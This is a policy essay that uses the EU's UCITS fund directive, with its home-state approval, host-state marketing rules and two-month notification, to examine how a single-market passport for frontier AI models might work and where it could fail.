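# A single-market passport for frontier AI: home-state approval, host-state add-on rules and the lessons of the UCITS fund directive

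## What a single-market passport is, and what it would approve in frontier AI

A single-market passport is the right to sell a product in every state of a group once one of them has authorised it. The state that authorises and supervises the product is the home state, and its regulator is the home authority. Every other state where the product is sold is a host state, and its regulator is a host authority. The European Union uses passports widely in finance. Its main example for ordinary savers is the UCITS fund (undertakings for collective investment in transferable securities), an investment fund that a manager can offer across the EU once one member state has authorised it. The UCITS regime dates from a 1985 directive. A similar passport for frontier AI would let a developer satisfy one country's regulator and then offer its model, or products built on it, in every other country in the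 group.

### Three ways to sell a medicine abroad

Ordinary medicines illustrate the alternatives to a passport. A company needs authorisation to market a medicine in the EU, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Authorisation of medicines*, but it can get that authorisation in several ways.

Suppose an Irish company makes a cough syrup and wants to sell it only in Ireland. It can apply to the Irish regulator, since national authorisation is still available for a medicine sold in a single country, according to the European Commission's *Authorisation procedures*. If separate approval were the only route, selling throughout the EU would take twenty-seven applications. Each country's assessors would read the same trial results, and they might disagree.

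Under mutual recognition, states agree to accept each other's approvals in place of their own, which avoids much of the repetition. Once Ireland has authorised the syrup, the company can apply to other member states to recognise that authorisation. *How medicines are authorised in Europe*, a guide from the Irish regulator, HPRA, also describes a variant for medicines that no member state has yet authorised. The company applies in several states at once and asks one of them, called the reference member state, to lead the assessment.

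For some medicines, the company can or must apply instead to a central body, the European Medicines Agency. The agency assesses the medicine, and the European Commission authorises it. A table in EUPATI's *Legal bodies responsible for regulatory procedures*, a course for patients, shows that this single authorisation is valid throughout the EU and in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

A passport is the most automatic form of mutual recognition. The syrup company has to apply for recognition in each further country, whereas a passport holder goes through notification, which tells the host authority that an authorised product will be on sale in its territory. This requires trust, because the host authority gives up its own decision and its citizens come to depend on a regulator answerable to another country's parliament. Foster (2024), in *The Magnificent Seven*, surveyed the techniques states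 use to relieve foreign financial firms of local rules and found that trust was the element common to most of them.

Foster also found few mutual recognition agreements for financial services in international law. The European Commission has declared the rules of thirty-nine countries equivalent to the EU's for at least one financial purpose, but it made those decisions unilaterally. British financial firms lost their passports into the single market with Brexit. The passport developed in a union with a common legislature and court, which is some reason for caution about using it among countries that share neither.

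### Common rules and national additions

A host state can accept a foreign approval more easily if the foreign authority applied the same rules. EU legislators create common rules through harmonisation. Minimum harmonisation lets states set stricter rules than the common ones, while full harmonisation prevents them from setting either stricter or looser rules. If a common rule required the syrup's label to list side effects in type of at least eight points, Italy could insist on ten points under minimum harmonisation but would have to accept eight under full harmonisation. The EU's single-market programme combined minimum harmonisation with mutual recognition and home-state control, on the reasoning that shared minimum rules would keep standards from falling to those of the laxest state.

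Member states can require more than a common minimum standard. Many of the common rules are directives, which each state implements through its own legislation, and states often add national requirements when they do so. This is called gold-plating. When a home state gold-plates, it mainly burdens its own producers. Host add-on rules weaken a passport because they are national requirements that a host state applies to a product the home state has already authorised. For example, Italy's ten-point label becomes a host add-on rule when Italy requires it on an Irish syrup that met the common standard in Dublin.

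EU law generally allows such demands only where the host state can justify them by the public interest. Legislation may also leave a whole subject to the host state, as it did with the marketing of funds. Marketing covers how firms advertise, document, distribute and support a product locally, as distinct from the product itself.

Under home-state control, a seller needs to know one country's law instead of twenty-seven. But a buyer in Italy is unlikely to know what protection Irish law offers, and will probably complain in Italian to an Italian authority when something goes wrong.

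### Why regulators protect the buyers of funds

An investment fund pools the money of many people, and a manager invests the pool in shares, bonds and other assets. In an open-ended fund people can join and leave as they please. The fund issues new units to those who pay in, and it buys back the units of those who want their money. The price of a unit follows from the value of the pool:

price per unit = (assets − liabilities) ÷ number of units

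A fund with €101 million of assets, €1 million of debts and 10 million units would therefore pay €10 for each unit.

Fund buyers depend on figures they cannot check. If the manager overstates the value of the assets, people who leave early take out too much and those who stay bear the loss. If the assets are hard to sell and many investors ask for their money at once, the manager may have to sell at low prices or suspend payments. A dishonest manager can also steal investors' money. The customers are often households with modest savings, and the damage may stay hidden for years. Regulators therefore vet managers, restrict what a retail fund may buy, require a separate institution to look after the assets, and prescribe the documents that buyers receive.

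Funds also differ from cough syrup, which has a fixed formula, because their holdings can change every day. An authority therefore approves the rules the manager must follow rather than a particular portfolio, and it has to keep supervising the fund afterwards. AI developers likewise change their products after release, sometimes without customers noticing.

### The model and the system built on it

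A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models. The definition in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The advocacy group points out that this benchmark is relative and changes over time. Any law that required approval for frontier models would need a way to regularly update which models qualify.

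A model is a trained neural network. It consists mainly of weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the network turns an input into an output. An AI system is a product built on a model. It adds an interface, tools such as web search or the ability to run code, and safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests. The same model can power a homework helper, a programming assistant and software that ranks job applicants.

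Existing law already separates AI models from their applications. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software and exam scoring as examples of high-risk uses. The Act puts the most capable models in a separate category, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which carries extra safety duties. Chinese practice has a comparable division. By the end of February 2026, providers had completed filings for 796 generative AI services and registrations for a further 481 applications or functions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. When an application uses an already filed model through a programming interface, a local office handles the registration instead of the national body.

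A passport would have to attach to either the model or the system. A home authority that approved the model could test once for abilities that carry over into every product, such as skill at cyberattacks or knowledge useful for biological weapons. It could not vouch for all the safeguards, because developers add many of them to the system. Approving the system would cover something closer to what the customer uses. But one model may support thousands of systems, and every new tool or altered filter would raise the question of whether the approval still held.

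Whether the passport covers the model or the whole chatbot also affects how much is left to host states. Suppose France requires chatbots to check their users' ages. If the passport covers only the model, it doesn't affect the French rule, and the developer must comply. If it covers the whole chatbot, the French rule is a host add-on to an approved product, and somebody has to decide whether France may impose it. A passport for models would be easier for governments to agree on but less useful to the companies that held it.

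Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, fit badly into either version. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that such models are difficult to control once released. A home authority that withdrew its approval could not recall the copies already downloaded.

### Why anyone would want an AI passport

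The simplest argument for a passport is that it avoids repeated work. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before their release to selected partners, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. If each of the EU's twenty-seven members took 30 days, one after another, the last would finish after 810 days, when the model would be long out of date. Parallel reviews would shorten the wait to a month, but the developer would still have to support twenty-seven rounds of testing and give twenty-seven agencies access to an unreleased model. Each additional agency with access would increase the risk of a leak.

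Most of those agencies could not do the testing anyway. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models before release with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Few other governments have such arrangements. Britain's AI Security Institute has an international reputation, but the Commons committee noted that it is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models before release. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) acknowledges that European officials have complained of being excluded from some frontier testing. A small country acting alone would presumably do worse, and a passport would let it rely on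 an authority that has the staff and access.

Developers might also release models late in small states, or not at all, if they judged a separate approval not worth the trouble. Even the EU has had to wait for a model. In June 2026, a US export order cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, from Anthropic's Mythos, while early testers such as Cisco and Dragos kept their access to a preview version (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

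The episode is weaker support for a passport than it may seem, because the obstacles were an American export order and a restricted release, not a European approval procedure. A passport would give a developer the right to enter a market, but it would not oblige the developer to use that right or stop the home state from forbidding exports.

In December 2026 Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory independent checks before release and warned that further rules could make advanced American systems harder for Britain to obtain, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). His warning is a prediction and doesn't show that any developer has threatened to leave. A passport is meant to relieve this worry, since a host state could rely on another state's approval instead of requiring its own. But Britain has not given up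 its own checks entirely. According to Smith's critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the government proposed a clause in October that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If many governments took such powers, developers would face the duplicate checks that a passport is meant to remove.

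### No licence yet to recognise

A passport presupposes an authorisation. Unless a home authority approves something, host states have nothing to recognise.

As of early December 2026, the United States, the EU and the UK do not require developers to get a licence before releasing a frontier model, although the Center for American Progress argues that the US government's handling of recent releases amounts to a licence requirement in practice. China comes closest. Providers of certain public-facing generative AI services must complete a filing there, and the authorities may take down services whose providers have not, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). But that duty applies to offering the service to the public, not to releasing a model.

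A passport would save developers twenty-six approvals if they would otherwise need twenty-seven, but it would add one if they would otherwise need none. The Center for Data Innovation's objection that approval before release would slow innovation without making models safer therefore applies as much to the passport's first step as to any national licence. The case for a passport is strong only if governments are going to require approvals anyway. Some may do so. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would give the US government power over releases, though it remains a proposal.

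An approving authority would also have no agreed standard to start from. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including US state bills, the EU's code of practice and voluntary company commitments. All nine call for a safety framework, published in some form, and for risks to be assessed and reduced. They differ on which models and harms to cover, with the EU going further than any US state law, and on whether to require outside evaluation. The last difference is the most awkward for an approval system, because someone other than the developer has to judge the evidence.

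### Four questions to ask of any passport

Passports for funds, for crypto-asset firms and for AI differ a good deal in their legal detail. Four questions make them comparable.

- Who approves the product? The answer includes whether that authority has the skill and the access to judge it, and whether companies can shop around for a lenient one.
- What may host states add? A short list of permitted additions can still undo a passport if it includes something every seller needs, such as local documents or a local agent.
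- Who settles disputes? A host authority may think the home authority careless, or a developer may think a host rule unlawful. A court or a central supervisor can decide between them, but if neither has the power, the host state is likely to act alone.
- What happens when the product changes? Somebody has to say how large a change requires fresh approval, whether host authorities hear of it, and whether sales may continue in the meantime. For a model that gains new tools a month after its approval, the original tests may describe a product that is no longer on sale.

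## The 1985 fund directive: what the home state approves and what the host state may add

The Council of the European Communities created the UCITS passport in *Council Directive 85/611/EEC* (1985). Most member states had to put it into effect by 1 October 1989, but Greece and Portugal had until April 1992. Most of the directive's 59 articles concern the fund itself. Only Articles 44 to 48 deal specifically with selling it abroad, and most of the passport's later problems arose from those articles.

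### What the home authority approves

Under Article 4, a fund may not operate as a UCITS until its home authority has authorised it, and that authorisation is "valid for all Member States". For a fund set up by contract or as a trust, the authority must approve the management company, the fund's rules and the choice of depositary, the separate institution that keeps the assets. It must refuse authorisation if the directors lack experience or a good reputation.

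This last check is weaker than it sounds. Vandamme (1988) points out in *Towards a European Market for the Undertakings for Collective Investment* that the authority only has to refuse when a director is unfit for the job, without having to establish that every director is fit. Vandamme ran the European Commission's securities division from 1973 to 1986 and followed the negotiations throughout, though his commentary gives his own views and not the Commission's.

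A fund's home is the state where the fund company, or the company that manages the fund, has its registered office. Article 3 requires the head office to be in the same state. Vandamme explained that this rule was meant to prevent "letter-box" funds, run from outside the Community, and to keep the documents where the supervisor could inspect them. Managers could still make investment decisions elsewhere, for example in the United States for American shares.

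The common rules limit what the fund may do with investors' money. At least 90% of its investments must be in securities traded on stock exchanges or similar regulated markets, or in newly issued ones about to be listed there. No more than 5% of its assets may be in the securities of one company, although the home state can raise this to 10% if the holdings above 5% total no more than 40% of the fund. The fund may not buy precious metals or sell securities it does not own. It may borrow only within narrow limits, and only if the home state allows it.

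Several governments made these limits a condition of opening their markets. They also worried that funds might change after gaining access. According to Vandamme, some experts suggested letting a UCITS convert into another kind of fund if it warned its investors and offered to buy back their units free of charge. The negotiators rejected the idea because a manager could have used the passport to attract customers abroad, switched their money into gold, and counted on most of them to stay. Article 1(5) bans conversion, so a manager who wants a different kind of fund has to wind up the old one and start again.

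### Two kinds of national addition

The directive treats rules about the fund differently from rules about selling it, so it is misleading to say, as short descriptions often do, that member states may add their own rules to protect investors.

Article 1(7) lets a state impose stricter or additional requirements on funds situated in its own territory, but Article 1(6) prevents it from imposing them on funds from other member states. A host state may apply no other provisions "in the field covered by this Directive" to a visiting fund, apart from a few listed exceptions. Under the main exception, Article 44, a visiting fund must obey host laws that fall outside that field, chiefly laws about marketing.

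Suppose Belgium decides that 5% in one company is too risky and sets a limit of 3%. A Belgian fund with €100 million may then hold only €3 million of any one company's shares. A Luxembourg fund of the same size may hold €5 million, or €10 million if Luxembourg has raised its limit, and Belgium must still let it be sold in Brussels. The stricter rule protects Belgian savers only if they choose a Belgian fund. It also gives Belgian managers less freedom than their Luxembourg competitors.

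Vandamme concluded from this handicap that states would have to avoid extra rules that put their own funds at a disadvantage. A home state therefore has an incentive to keep its rules close to the common minimum. A manager who finds the home state too strict can set up the next fund in another country and sell it back across the border.

A marketing rule creates the opposite incentive. If Belgium bans doorstep selling of funds, the ban applies equally to Belgian and Luxembourg funds, so Belgian managers are at no disadvantage. They may even have an advantage, because they already have a local bank, a local lawyer and staff who know the rule, whereas a foreign manager has to find them in each new country. Article 44(3) forbids discrimination, but a rule that treats everyone equally can still cost foreigners more. A government that distrusts foreign funds therefore has a reason to act on that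 distrust through marketing rules, even when its real objection is to the funds themselves.

### Where the host state's territory begins

The system depends on knowing which laws fall outside "the field governed by this Directive", but the directive does not list them. The Commission's original proposal referred to "marketing rules", meaning mainly rules on trade registration, promotion, unfair competition and direct selling. The negotiators dropped the phrase because they also wanted to include rules that might not strictly count as marketing. Vandamme admitted that the replacement was not entirely clear either.

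By his account, the directive's field included the authorisation of funds, their structure, management and investments, the information they published, and their supervision. A host state could add nothing on these subjects, even where the common rules had gaps. For instance, the directive had no rules on avoiding conflicts of interest and set no minimum share of assets that a fund had to keep in cash. A host state with rules on these matters could apply them only to its own funds. For funds from elsewhere in the single market, it had to accept whatever the home state required.

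The European Commission's *Respective powers retained by the Home Member State* (2007) divided powers between home and host states in much the same way, although it acknowledged that no definitive list of host powers was possible. Host states could regulate distribution networks, cold calling and advertising, but they could not exclude an authorised fund as unsuitable for small investors, because that would reopen the home authority's decision.

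Whether a host state could require a change could depend on which document the text appeared in. Belgium, for example, could demand a clearer risk warning in a fund's advertising leaflet but not in its prospectus, the document that sets out the fund's terms for buyers, because the prospectus was the home state's responsibility. Host rules also had to be necessary to protect investors, and a host state had to show that a milder rule would not have been enough. The Commission published this guidance more than seventeen years after the deadline for applying the directive, and it created no rights or obligations.

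In 2004 Belgium extended its annual tax on investment funds to foreign funds sold there. A Luxembourg company paid €185,739.34 for 2006 and sued to get it back, partly on the ground that it already paid a similar tax at home. In *État belge, SPF Finances v NN (L) International SA* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the directive did not cover taxation and that Belgium could levy the tax because it applied to Belgian and foreign funds alike. The double taxation resulted from two states each using their power to tax.

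The Court of Justice of the European Union did reject the penalty. A Belgian court could ban a foreign fund from future sales in Belgium if the fund failed to file its declaration or pay the tax. The ban had no time limit, and the law provided no milder alternative. Belgian funds faced closures of three months to five years, and only after a criminal conviction. The court found that the ban was harsher than the penalty for Belgian funds and more severe than tax collection required. A host state could therefore impose a cost on all funds, but had less freedom in how it punished those that didn't pay.

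### Local facilities and local languages

Article 45 required a fund sold in another member state to make arrangements there for paying investors, buying back their units and supplying information. Without these arrangements, an investor in Liège might have had to deal with a bank in Luxembourg to get her savings back. The fund could use an existing local bank or set up its own office. Vandamme thought that the host state could not also require a legal representative, because that would make the right to sell across borders conditional on having an establishment in the country.

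Belgian law required foreign funds to appoint an organisation for these tasks. A later dispute shows how little such an organisation could do for an investor. In January 1996 Philippe Gruslin bought units in a Luxembourg fund directly from Citibank Luxembourg. That December he asked for certificates proving he owned them from Citibank Belgium, the fund's local agent, which told him to ask in Luxembourg. He sued.

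As Advocate General in *Gruslin v Beobank SA/NV*, Jääskinen (2014) advised the Court of Justice to reject the claim. He read Article 45 narrowly, since every additional host requirement would be an obstacle to selling across borders. In his account, a local agent passes on money it has received from the fund, forwards redemption requests and distributes the fund's information, but has no duty to pay if the fund does not. Agence Europe's *UCITS not required to send certificates to other member states* (2014) reports that the Court agreed that a fund did not have to ensure delivery of certificates. Jääskinen also observed that local agents mattered less to investors than in the 1980s, because people could now find information and move money across borders online.

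Under Article 47, a fund must give host investors the same documents that it publishes at home, in at least one of the host state's official languages. The home state decides what the documents contain. If Luxembourg requires quarterly reports, a Luxembourg fund has to supply them in Italy too, even if Italian funds report only twice a year.

Even here, the division between home-state and host-state powers was uncertain. Vandamme denied that a host state could ask for changes to suit local circumstances, but then suggested that the directive's aims might imply a duty to make them. He also thought a host state could require a fund to publish its information in newspapers, arguing that Article 47 governed the content of the information and Article 45 governed how it was made available.

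### Two months' notice

Article 46 sets out the notification procedure. The fund must inform both its home authority and the host authority that it intends to sell in the host state. At the same time it must send the host authority:

- an attestation from the home authority that the fund meets the directive's conditions
- the fund rules, or the instruments of incorporation if the fund is a company
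- the prospectus
- the latest annual report and any later half-yearly report, where these exist
- details of its plans for marketing the units in the host state.

Sales may begin two months later without the host authority's approval, unless it has issued a reasoned decision against the marketing arrangements. Britain's version appeared in *Regulation of Investment Business*, the first part of its Financial Services Act 1986, which required the fund's operator to give written notice at least two months before inviting people in Britain to invest, and to specify how it would invite them. Under the later *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the British regulator had to send any objection to the home state's authorities as well as to the operator.

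Under Article 46, a host authority can object to a fund's launch only on the basis of Article 44(1), which covers host laws outside the harmonised field, or Article 45, which covers local facilities. Article 46 does not mention Article 44(2), which allows a fund to advertise in the host state but requires it to follow that state's advertising rules. On a literal reading, a host authority cannot block a launch over the fund's planned advertisements and can act only after the fund breaks an advertising rule.

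The European Commission disagreed in a footnote to its 2007 guidance, arguing that Article 44(2) only illustrated Article 44(1), so host authorities could review advertising before sales began. Vandamme's commentary gives this some support, since he also thought the duty to follow advertising rules only repeated the general duty. But the Council of Ministers gave advertising its own paragraph and then left that paragraph out of the permitted grounds. The literal reading fits the text better, and the Commission's guidance was not binding.

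The host authority also could not use the procedure to question whether the fund deserved its authorisation. The Committee of European Securities Regulators, a network of national authorities, confirmed in its guidelines on the procedure that differing interpretations of the directive could not justify a refusal (CESR, 2006). For example, if Italian officials believed that Luxembourg had misunderstood the investment limits, they still had to let the fund in.

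Two gaps in Article 46 left national authorities some discretion. The directive did not define "marketing", so national definitions ranged from narrow to very broad, and a fund could need to give notice in one country for an activity that required none in another. Article 46 also had no rule for incomplete files. Under the guidelines, the two months began only once the authority had received everything, but it had to tell the fund about any missing documents within one month.

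### A Luxembourg fund in three countries

In an invented example, managers in Luxembourg create a fund called Alzette Shares, with all its documents in French. The Luxembourg authority approves the management company, the fund rules and the depositary, and issues the attestation. If the authority had not decided within six months of a complete application, the managers could have gone to court under Article 51.

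They now want to sell the fund in Belgium, Italy and Britain, then a member state. They send each authority the attestation, the fund rules, the prospectus and a local marketing plan. Alzette is new, so it has no annual or half-yearly report to include. All three files are complete on 7 July, so the two-month period will end on 7 September.

Suppose Italy bans doorstep selling of all funds and Belgium limits its own funds to 3% in any one company.

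| Host state | What the managers must prepare | Objection the host may raise | Objection the host may not raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | No translation, because French is an official language; a Belgian organisation to make payments, redeem units and supply information | The fund has not appointed that organisation (Article 45) | The fund may hold more than 3% in one company |
| Italy | Italian translations; local facilities; a plan that follows Italian selling rules | The plan relies on doorstep selling (Article 44(1)) | The fund is too risky for small savers |
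| Britain | English translations; local facilities; a notice explaining how the operator will invite investors | Investors have nowhere in Britain to redeem their units (Article 45) | Luxembourg applied the investment limits wrongly |

The Belgian authority finds everything in order and does not reply. Alzette can go on sale there on 7 September.

On 12 August, Italian officials notice the plan for doorstep selling. Under the directive's original text, sales may begin unless the officials issue a reasoned decision by 7 September. The text does not let them pause the two-month period, and it contains no procedure for the managers to submit a corrected plan. Vandamme expected authorities to ask for a second set of details.

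CESR later filled this gap with a procedure that its members adopted voluntarily. Under it, the officials could send the managers a written warning on 12 August, which would stop the clock with 26 days left. If the managers submitted a new plan on 26 August, this time selling through banks, the remaining 26 days would run until 21 September. The launch would be delayed by the two weeks the managers took to reply.

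The British file includes a draft newspaper advertisement that breaks a local rule on describing past returns. Read literally, Article 46 does not let the British authority delay the launch for this reason, but the authority can act if the advertisement appears. On the Commission's interpretation, the authority could object before 7 September.

The managers needed one authorisation, but they also had to prepare three notices, two sets of translations and three sets of local facilities. The directive itself requires most of this extra work, even if every host authority follows the rules perfectly. To sell in all eleven other member states in 1989, they would have had to give eleven notices.

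### After the launch

Once Alzette is on sale, Article 49 keeps Luxembourg, its home state, responsible for supervising the fund in every country, while each host state supervises compliance with the articles on cross-border selling. Article 52 divides the power to punish in the same way. If the managers overstate the value of Alzette's shares, only Luxembourg may act, even if most of the investors live in Italy. Italy may act if they return to doorstep selling, and Vandamme thought that a host authority could order a fund to suspend sales for such a breach.

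Host authorities had to rely on Luxembourg for information as well. Luxembourg had to tell them without delay if it withdrew Alzette's authorisation, took another serious measure against the fund or stopped it from redeeming units. All the authorities had to cooperate, but the directive gave a host authority no emergency power to step in if it thought the home authority was failing to supervise the fund itself.

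Under Article 4, the managers also needed approval from the home authority in Luxembourg to amend the fund rules or to replace the management company or depositary. Article 46 did not require them to start another two-month notice period abroad after such a change.

The directive set up a Contact Committee of national representatives and Commission officials. Under Article 53, members could discuss practical problems and consult each other about both kinds of national addition, and the committee could advise the Commission on amending the directive. It might have discussed Italy's rules on doorstep selling, but the same article barred it from judging the merits of decisions in individual cases, so it could not have told Italy to admit Alzette.

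The managers would have had to go to a national court for that. Article 51 required authorities to give reasons for any refusal and guaranteed a right to challenge it. Vandamme noted that the directive did not settle whether judges could reconsider the decision itself or only check that it was lawful. The Commission could also take a member state to the Court of Justice for breaking Community law, but that might not have helped a fund waiting to go on sale.

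Few disputes seem to have reached the Court. In 2014 Jääskinen knew of no earlier case in which the Court had interpreted the directive's substantive provisions. Host authorities may have rarely overstepped their powers, but a manager facing years of litigation also had good reason to give the authority what it wanted and start selling. Gruslin asked for his certificates in 1996, and by the time the Court ruled in September 2014, the EU had already replaced the directive.

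## How national marketing rules weakened the fund passport, 1989 to 2011

The fund passport became available in most member states in October 1989, and managers used it widely. UCITS assets grew from about €1.1 trillion in 1993 to €4.9 trillion in 2005, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2006). CESR (2005), the network of national regulators, reported in a consultation paper on simplifying the notification procedure that managers had filed more than 29,000 cross-border notifications by October 2005. It also noted that the market had grown without extensive cross-border fraud or mis-selling.

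Managers launched similar funds in several countries, whereas a true single market would have let them run one European share fund and sell it everywhere. Only 17% of funds were on sale in three or more member states. The average European fund was a fifth of the size of the average American one, and small funds are more expensive to run relative to their size. Fixed costs of €200,000 a year are 0.4% of a €50 million fund but only 0.08% of a €250 million fund. The European Commission estimated that Europe was missing savings of between €2 billion and €6 billion.

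Even the cross-border figures make the passport look more successful than it was. A German bank could set up a fund in Luxembourg and sell it only to its own customers in Germany. Such "round-trip" funds counted as cross-border business, although no foreign competitor had entered the German market. Funds from Luxembourg and Dublin made up about two-thirds of EU fund sales in 2005, but nobody knew how much of that was round-trip business.

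### How notification became a second examination

The Commission chose to leave marketing rules to the host states. *"Mutual Recognition" and Cross-Border Financial Services in the European Community* (Warner, 1992) traces the decision to the original proposal of 1976. The Commission reasoned that a host state had the strongest interest in how firms sold funds to its residents and was best placed to police those sales. It also expected that trying to agree common marketing rules would seriously delay the directive, which took nine years to negotiate even without them.

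National rules added to the paperwork. Suppose the managers of Alzette Shares, the invented Luxembourg fund, wanted to enter several more countries in 2005. They would need the documents on the directive's list, and many host authorities also required certification that these were the latest versions on file with the home authority. Without it, a manager might give investors abroad a prospectus that no regulator had seen. But the managers had to obtain the certificates before the two-month notification period could begin.

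Other demands varied by country. According to a 2005 report by two industry associations, the European EFAMA and the British IMA, which the European Commission drew on, only the UK asked for nothing beyond the directive's requirements. Seven states, including Austria, Belgium and Sweden, wanted a special addendum. When a fund added a new portfolio, France wanted two directors to certify that the prospectus was accurate. Germany wanted letters from the fund's local paying and information agents confirming their roles, and proof that the fund had paid its fee. Spain wanted a director's letter confirming that the documents met the Spanish regulator's requirements.

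Some of these demands were probably lawful. The directive required local facilities for paying investors, so German officials had grounds to ask whether a paying agent had agreed to act. The French certificate is harder to defend, because the prospectus was the home authority's responsibility. The Commission accepted that some extra requirements might come from national marketing rules and be lawful.

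The directive had no rules for notifying umbrella funds, which are single legal funds divided into sub-funds, each with its own portfolio. CESR found that some host states treated describing a sub-fund in the prospectus as marketing it. Managers selling there had to notify every sub-fund, even if they meant to sell only a few. France charged foreign funds €1,000 a year per sub-fund. At that rate, a manager selling three of twenty sub-funds would pay €3,000 a year if only those three counted and €20,000 if all of them did.

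Translation and local advice added to the cost of notification. Some host authorities required more translation than the directive did, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment of the Legislative Proposal Amending the UCITS Directive* (2008). Managers also hired local lawyers and consultants to prepare the file and deal with officials. One firm estimated its legal spending on notification at about €300,000 a year.

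The consultancy CRA asked fund managers and regulators how long the procedures took. The European Commission published the answers in 2006, together with the fees:

| State | Time to authorise a new domestic fund | Time to process a foreign fund's notification | Notification fee for a single fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 1–2 weeks | 2 months | Rises with assets and new sales |
| France | 4 weeks on average | 8 weeks, occasionally up to 6 months | €1,000 a year |
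| Germany | 3 weeks | 8 weeks | €1,500, with a lower annual fee |
| Ireland | 6–8 weeks on average | 2 weeks | None |
| Italy | 20 days for the prospectus, 40 days for the fund rules | 2 months, but up to 16 weeks | €1,400 a year |
| Poland | 5–6 months | 2 months | €4,000 once |
| Spain | Typically 1 month, up to 2 | Typically 1 month, up to 2 | 0.014% of expected sales, within limits |
| Sweden | 3 months, or 6 for a complex fund | Usually 2 months, sometimes 4 weeks | About €540 a year |
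| UK | 6 weeks | 2 months | About €870, plus an annual fee |

Belgium took at most two weeks to examine a new fund in full, but two months to admit one that another country's authority had already examined. Poland and Sweden were slow with their own funds and faster with foreign ones, while Ireland processed notifications in two weeks and charged nothing. Some managers complained that the two-month limit had become the minimum time an authority took to ask for more information, with no guarantee of when the procedure would end.

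Several states charged as much for a notification as for a full authorisation. The Commission treated France as an exception. French funds paid €8 per million euros of assets, while foreign funds paid a flat €1,000, which the Commission expected to be much lower for all but very small funds. But French funds with less than €125 million in assets paid less than €1,000, and 54% of European funds managed less than €50 million. A foreign fund below €50 million paid more than two and a half times as much as a French fund of the same size.

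The most serious departure from the directive was host regulators' re-examination of the fund itself. In 2008 the European Commission reported cases of host regulators checking or questioning another state's authorisation, and others of them asking for changes to fund documents. In 2006 it had suggested that regulators distrusted one another, perhaps partly because some struggled to understand increasingly complex funds. The Commission thought the proper remedy for a home authority's misapplication of the directive was legal action against that state, but a host regulator with doubts about a fund that was about to go on sale could hardly wait for such a case to finish.

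### Small fees and costly delays

The direct costs were modest. EFAMA and IMA estimated that the industry spent more than €20 million on initial notifications and about €25 million a year on updating them. The annual cost was about five cents for every €10,000 invested, based on roughly €5 trillion of assets.

Managers cared more about time. A bank that wanted to profit from growing demand for Asian shares, for example, could put them in a fund or link a structured note to their price. Under EU prospectus rules, the home authority notified the host authority of the note within three days, whereas the fund might have to wait two months or more. Yet buyers of such notes often had less protection than buyers of a UCITS. Slow checks by host authorities could therefore steer savers towards products that regulators had vetted less carefully.

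Nobody measured how much business the delays prevented. The European Commission called the missed opportunities impossible to quantify. Most of the evidence came from fund managers, who stood to gain from a lighter procedure. The figures for named countries also date from 2004 to 2006, when some authorities were already getting faster. For earlier years, the main evidence is CESR's admission of "two decades of divergent national practice", which it blamed partly on ambiguities in the directive.

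### The list of permitted investments

The directive also left many funds without a passport. The 1985 rules required a UCITS to invest mainly in listed securities, which ruled out funds that invested mostly in bank deposits, property or other funds. A manager who wanted to sell one of these funds needed separate permission in each country, if the country allowed its sale at all.

By 1992, according to Warner, the European Commission was drafting an extension of the UCITS directive to cover money market funds, which hold short-term debt, and funds that invest in other UCITS. It presented a proposal, commonly known as UCITS II, in 1993. Member states could not agree on a common approach, and the Commission had to start again, according to its *Proposal for a European Parliament and Council Directive amending Directive 85/611/EEC* (1998).

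This time the Commission split the work into two proposals, one on the funds and one on the companies that managed them, so that a dispute over one would not delay the other. Member states adopted both as directives, together known as UCITS III. The directives have 2001 numbers but date from January 2002, and they took effect in February 2004. Funds could now hold money market instruments, deposits and units of other funds, and use derivatives as investments in their own right.

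More than ten years had passed since the 1993 draft. If an AI passport's list of permitted model abilities were written into legislation, it would go out of date much sooner.

The longer list also gave national authorities more to disagree about. Rouch and Smith, two lawyers at Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer, described a dispute in 2005 over hedge funds, which usually face fewer restrictions than retail funds and may borrow heavily or bet on falling prices. A UCITS could invest in another fund only if that fund met strict conditions on supervision and investor protection. But UCITS III also allowed derivatives linked to "financial indices", without defining which indices qualified. An index can track the average return of a group of hedge funds, so a UCITS could sign a contract on a notional €10 million under which a bank would pay it €800,000 if the index rose 8%. Its investors would gain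 or lose with the hedge funds, although the UCITS owned no units in them.

The British and Luxembourg authorities were willing to consider funds that used such contracts, while other authorities were not. This difference of interpretation became a cross-border problem because the passport required a host authority to admit a fund that it would have rejected from a domestic manager.

A similar question arose over gold. Funds could not buy the metal but could hold shares in a gold-mining company. Rouch and Smith asked why they should not also hold a structured note whose return followed the gold price. They favoured a liberal answer, but warned that wide differences between authorities encouraged managers to shop around and could damage investors' confidence.

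Rouch and Smith did not report any host authority blocking a hedge-fund-index fund, so the dispute does not prove that disagreements over investments delayed notification. But CESR argued that notification could run smoothly only once host authorities were confident that a fund met the UCITS rules, and it worked on the investment list and the notification procedure at the same time. In March 2007 the Commission adopted a further directive to clarify which instruments funds could hold.

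### What the 2001 reforms left undone

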